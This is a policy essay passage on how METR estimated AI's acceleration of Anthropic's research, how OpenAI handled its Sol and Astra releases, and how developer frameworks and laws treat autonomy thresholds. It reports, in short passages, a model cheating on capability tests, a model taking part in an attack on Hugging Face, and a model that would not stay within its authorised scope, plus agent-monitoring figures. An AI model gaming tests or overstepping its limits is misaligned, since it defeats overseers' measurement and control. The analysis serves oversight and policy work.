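METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it checked Anthropic's records rather than running its own tests.

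The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how test task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

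The estimate also depends on the comparison group, and falls to 1.4 when models from every developer are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A slow period before October 2025 could also exaggerate the change. If Anthropic's earlier pace was 20% below its normal one, a factor of 1.9 shrinks to about 1.5.

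After weighing nonpublic evidence as well as the index, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, so METR also had to determine why progress had sped up. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but described the estimate as substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

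In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But someone who prepares ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait a week for the computers to run them. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

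The amount of code merged has a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold increase would be worth only about a 2.7-fold increase. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and a researcher's output is different from the pace at which models improve.

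A simple way to combine METR's two estimates is

acceleration from AI = 1 + s × (g − 1)

where g is the growth rate compared with the earlier one and s is the share of the increase that AI caused. The columns below use METR's 80% and two invented alternatives:

| Growth compared with the earlier rate | AI caused 50% | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (lower bound) | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
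| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.8 (upper bound) | 1.90 | 2.44 | 2.80 |

The central estimates put AI's contribution at about 1.7, still some way below the threshold. If AI's share is 80%, total growth would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier rate to meet the threshold, which is well inside the confidence interval.

Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work. After reading their report alongside Anthropic's policy, she concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Her conclusion is reasonable given the published numbers, but they don't establish it. It is easier to defend if a doubling from any cause counts, or if AI's contribution is now well above its average over the past year. METR did find that the contribution was growing.

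### Anthropic's reply and what followed

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He promised a report within weeks that would cover Anthropic's position against its policy, along with new safety and security measures, but did not say whether the company had crossed its threshold.

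Anthropic does not appear to have published that report yet. It also has a lot at stake in the answer, because KSL reports that it planned to sell shares to the public in November, in what could be the largest offering ever. Rapid progress may appeal to investors, but if the company declared that it had crossed a safety threshold, it would take on obligations and face closer scrutiny. These incentives are a reason for someone else to decide whether the threshold has been crossed, or at least for the method of deciding to be published.

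McCandlish also defended the redactions to METR's report, whose full version ran to about 100 pages. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, and it applies to almost any good evidence about how AI speeds up research. A government body with a duty of confidentiality could read such evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena it.

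Some of the safeguards tied to the threshold are already partly in place. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that a monitoring system checks every action before it happens. That month the system blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. These figures show that Anthropic has built the monitoring, but not how many dangerous actions it misses.

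So far, the acceleration figure has contributed to an outside investigation and to promises of an analysis and stronger security. Anthropic has not announced that it delayed or restricted a model because of the figure.

### Two releases at OpenAI

OpenAI made opposite decisions about two models in 2026. For the first, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had three very different time horizons because of cheating. METR relied instead on a broader judgement that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, and OpenAI released Sol.

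That judgement was probably right about Sol's general ability. OpenAI had not promised to act on a time horizon, so the failed measurement had no automatic consequence. Such a promise would have forced it to delay the release or choose one of three incompatible numbers. But knowing that a model is about as capable as its competitors does not show what it will do when it gets stuck. That turned out to matter, because Sol played a small part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

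The second model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In late September, Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The reported problem was the model's propensity to act outside its instructions, not its ability to complete longer tasks, although such behaviour can do more damage when a model is more capable.

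A propensity result may be easier to act on than a time horizon. A high time horizon shows that a model could be dangerous if misused or given the wrong permissions, but a company can always reply that its safeguards will prevent this. A model that oversteps its instructions in a test has already shown the unwanted behaviour, and engineers can retrain it or tighten the harness, then run the same test again.

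Timing may explain as much as the type of measure. By September OpenAI had investigated the Hugging Face attack and found agents on government websites, so another model that exceeded its scope would have worried it more than the same result in May. OpenAI has not published the rate of violations, the number of runs or the limit it applied, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra failed a fixed test or executives judged the results too risky.

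### Why some figures led to action

The four decisions differ in ways that help explain what happened:

| Decision | Rule set beforehand | When the evidence arrived | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, research automation | A threshold, but no agreed measure | METR's review came three months after release | Some non-public material |
| Anthropic's July models, acceleration | A factor of two, but no agreed measure | METR's review came 16 weeks later | Extensive, with heavy redactions |
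| GPT-5.6 Sol | None based on a time horizon | Before release | METR tested the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None made public | Before release | None reported |

The company itself made the decision in every case. The only figure that stopped a release came from a test with no public rule and no reported outside access, but the result reached people with the authority to act on it before the release. This may be enough for a developer that is already worried. A public rule and outside access matter more when the developer would prefer to go ahead, because they let other people notice that it should have stopped.

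Anthropic set its threshold at a factor of two, but it had not publicly committed to an index, a comparison period, a way to separate AI's contribution from other causes, or a way to handle uncertainty. Each of these choices can change whether the threshold is met, so a rule has to specify them too.

A rule also has to remain in force until it is needed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company's policy no longer contained that promise in May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 became the first model to require third-level protections. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated. Anthropic later pointed out that the new policy did include capability thresholds for the fourth level, but it did not include the detailed warning-sign tests that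 the company had originally promised.

Acceleration is especially hard to measure in time, because it takes several models to show that a trend has changed. METR's review of the July models appeared on 5 November. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in the intervening 16 weeks. The Indian Express reports that training runs for two further internal models had finished by October. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the August report as describing one of its models as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". A verdict on the July models is therefore little help in deciding whether Anthropic should use its newest ones. In its earlier review, METR had recommended that the company look for indicators that would change sooner.

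Outside access changed what informed people believed, though it has not changed a release. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who study this question full-time had expected much less than METR eventually estimated, which suggests that public information was a poor guide.

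### What the developers' frameworks require

The same estimate would have different consequences at different companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they define it differently. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework:

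| Developer | Threshold for faster research | Threshold for replacing or matching researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress | Earlier versions: AI can do the work of an entry-level remote researcher |
| OpenAI | "Critical": a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | "High": like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
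| Google DeepMind | Progress speeds up substantially, for example twofold, from 2020–2024 rates | AI can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

An acceleration of 1.9 times would be close to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds but far below OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up. Even the first two may differ in practice, because a company that progressed unusually fast in 2024 has a higher baseline to double. OpenAI's "High" level doesn't require a growth rate, but someone has to decide whether an agent is as useful as a mid-career engineer. OpenAI listed "long-range autonomy", the quality closest to a time horizon, only as a research area, with no threshold that would trigger a safeguard.

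Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides.

Anthropic has moved towards a more flexible policy. Version 3, in force since February 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of planned safety work. It also separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes points at which the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that appoints some of the directors) can veto a major advance in capabilities. He concludes that the policy is a plan of action rather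 than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

Without this flexibility, a company bound to a faulty number may have to stop for no good reason while competitors continue, and autonomy figures have turned out to be faulty fairly often. The objection is that flexibility removes the main advantage of a threshold, which is that the decision is made before anyone knows what the company would give up by following it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticizes Anthropic for dropping, in version 3, its unilateral promise to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by pointing to costly choices such as delaying Claude Mythos. Those choices are some evidence of good faith, but nobody could have used them to predict what Anthropic would do with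 an acceleration factor of 1.97.

### Autonomy in law

The European Union's AI Act uses the word "autonomy" in several places but never gives a unit for it. Its definition of an AI system covers machines designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which its introductory text explains as some independence from human involvement. This is close to granted autonomy. The Act also requires human oversight of a high-risk system to suit the system's level of autonomy, among other things. Annex XIII includes autonomy in its criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. It lists autonomy with benchmark results, the ability to learn new tasks and the tools a model can use, so the meaning there seems closer to tested autonomy.

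The European Commission can therefore consider a time horizon when it classifies a model, but the Act doesn't specify how long a horizon would be too long, at what success rate, or with which harness. Classification depends mainly on computing power. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers can calculate this before they finish training, and it doesn't depend on the harness or on whether the model cheats. But it is a poor measure of autonomy, because two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in how well they work alone. A smaller model with a good harness may fall below this threshold, and the Commission would then have to use the other criteria to justify including it.

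Developers of models classified this way must test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It requires every signatory to assess several risks, including loss of control over a model, and lists both capabilities and propensities as possible sources of risk. Signatories define their own risk tiers, mostly in terms of capabilities, and estimate when their models will reach the next tier. They normally must also use independent evaluators.

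The code therefore requires developers to write down a rule and gives outsiders some access, but the rules can differ between developers. One company could set a tier at a doubling of research speed and another at a fivefold increase, and both could follow the code.

California takes a similar approach in SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains their thresholds, and to comply with it. This gives a company's own promises some legal force, so the company has a reason to promise less. Calvin accuses Anthropic of promising less by writing a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its main policy and, he claims, has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. If he is right, the law would not cover the use of AI that Anthropic's acceleration threshold was meant to control.
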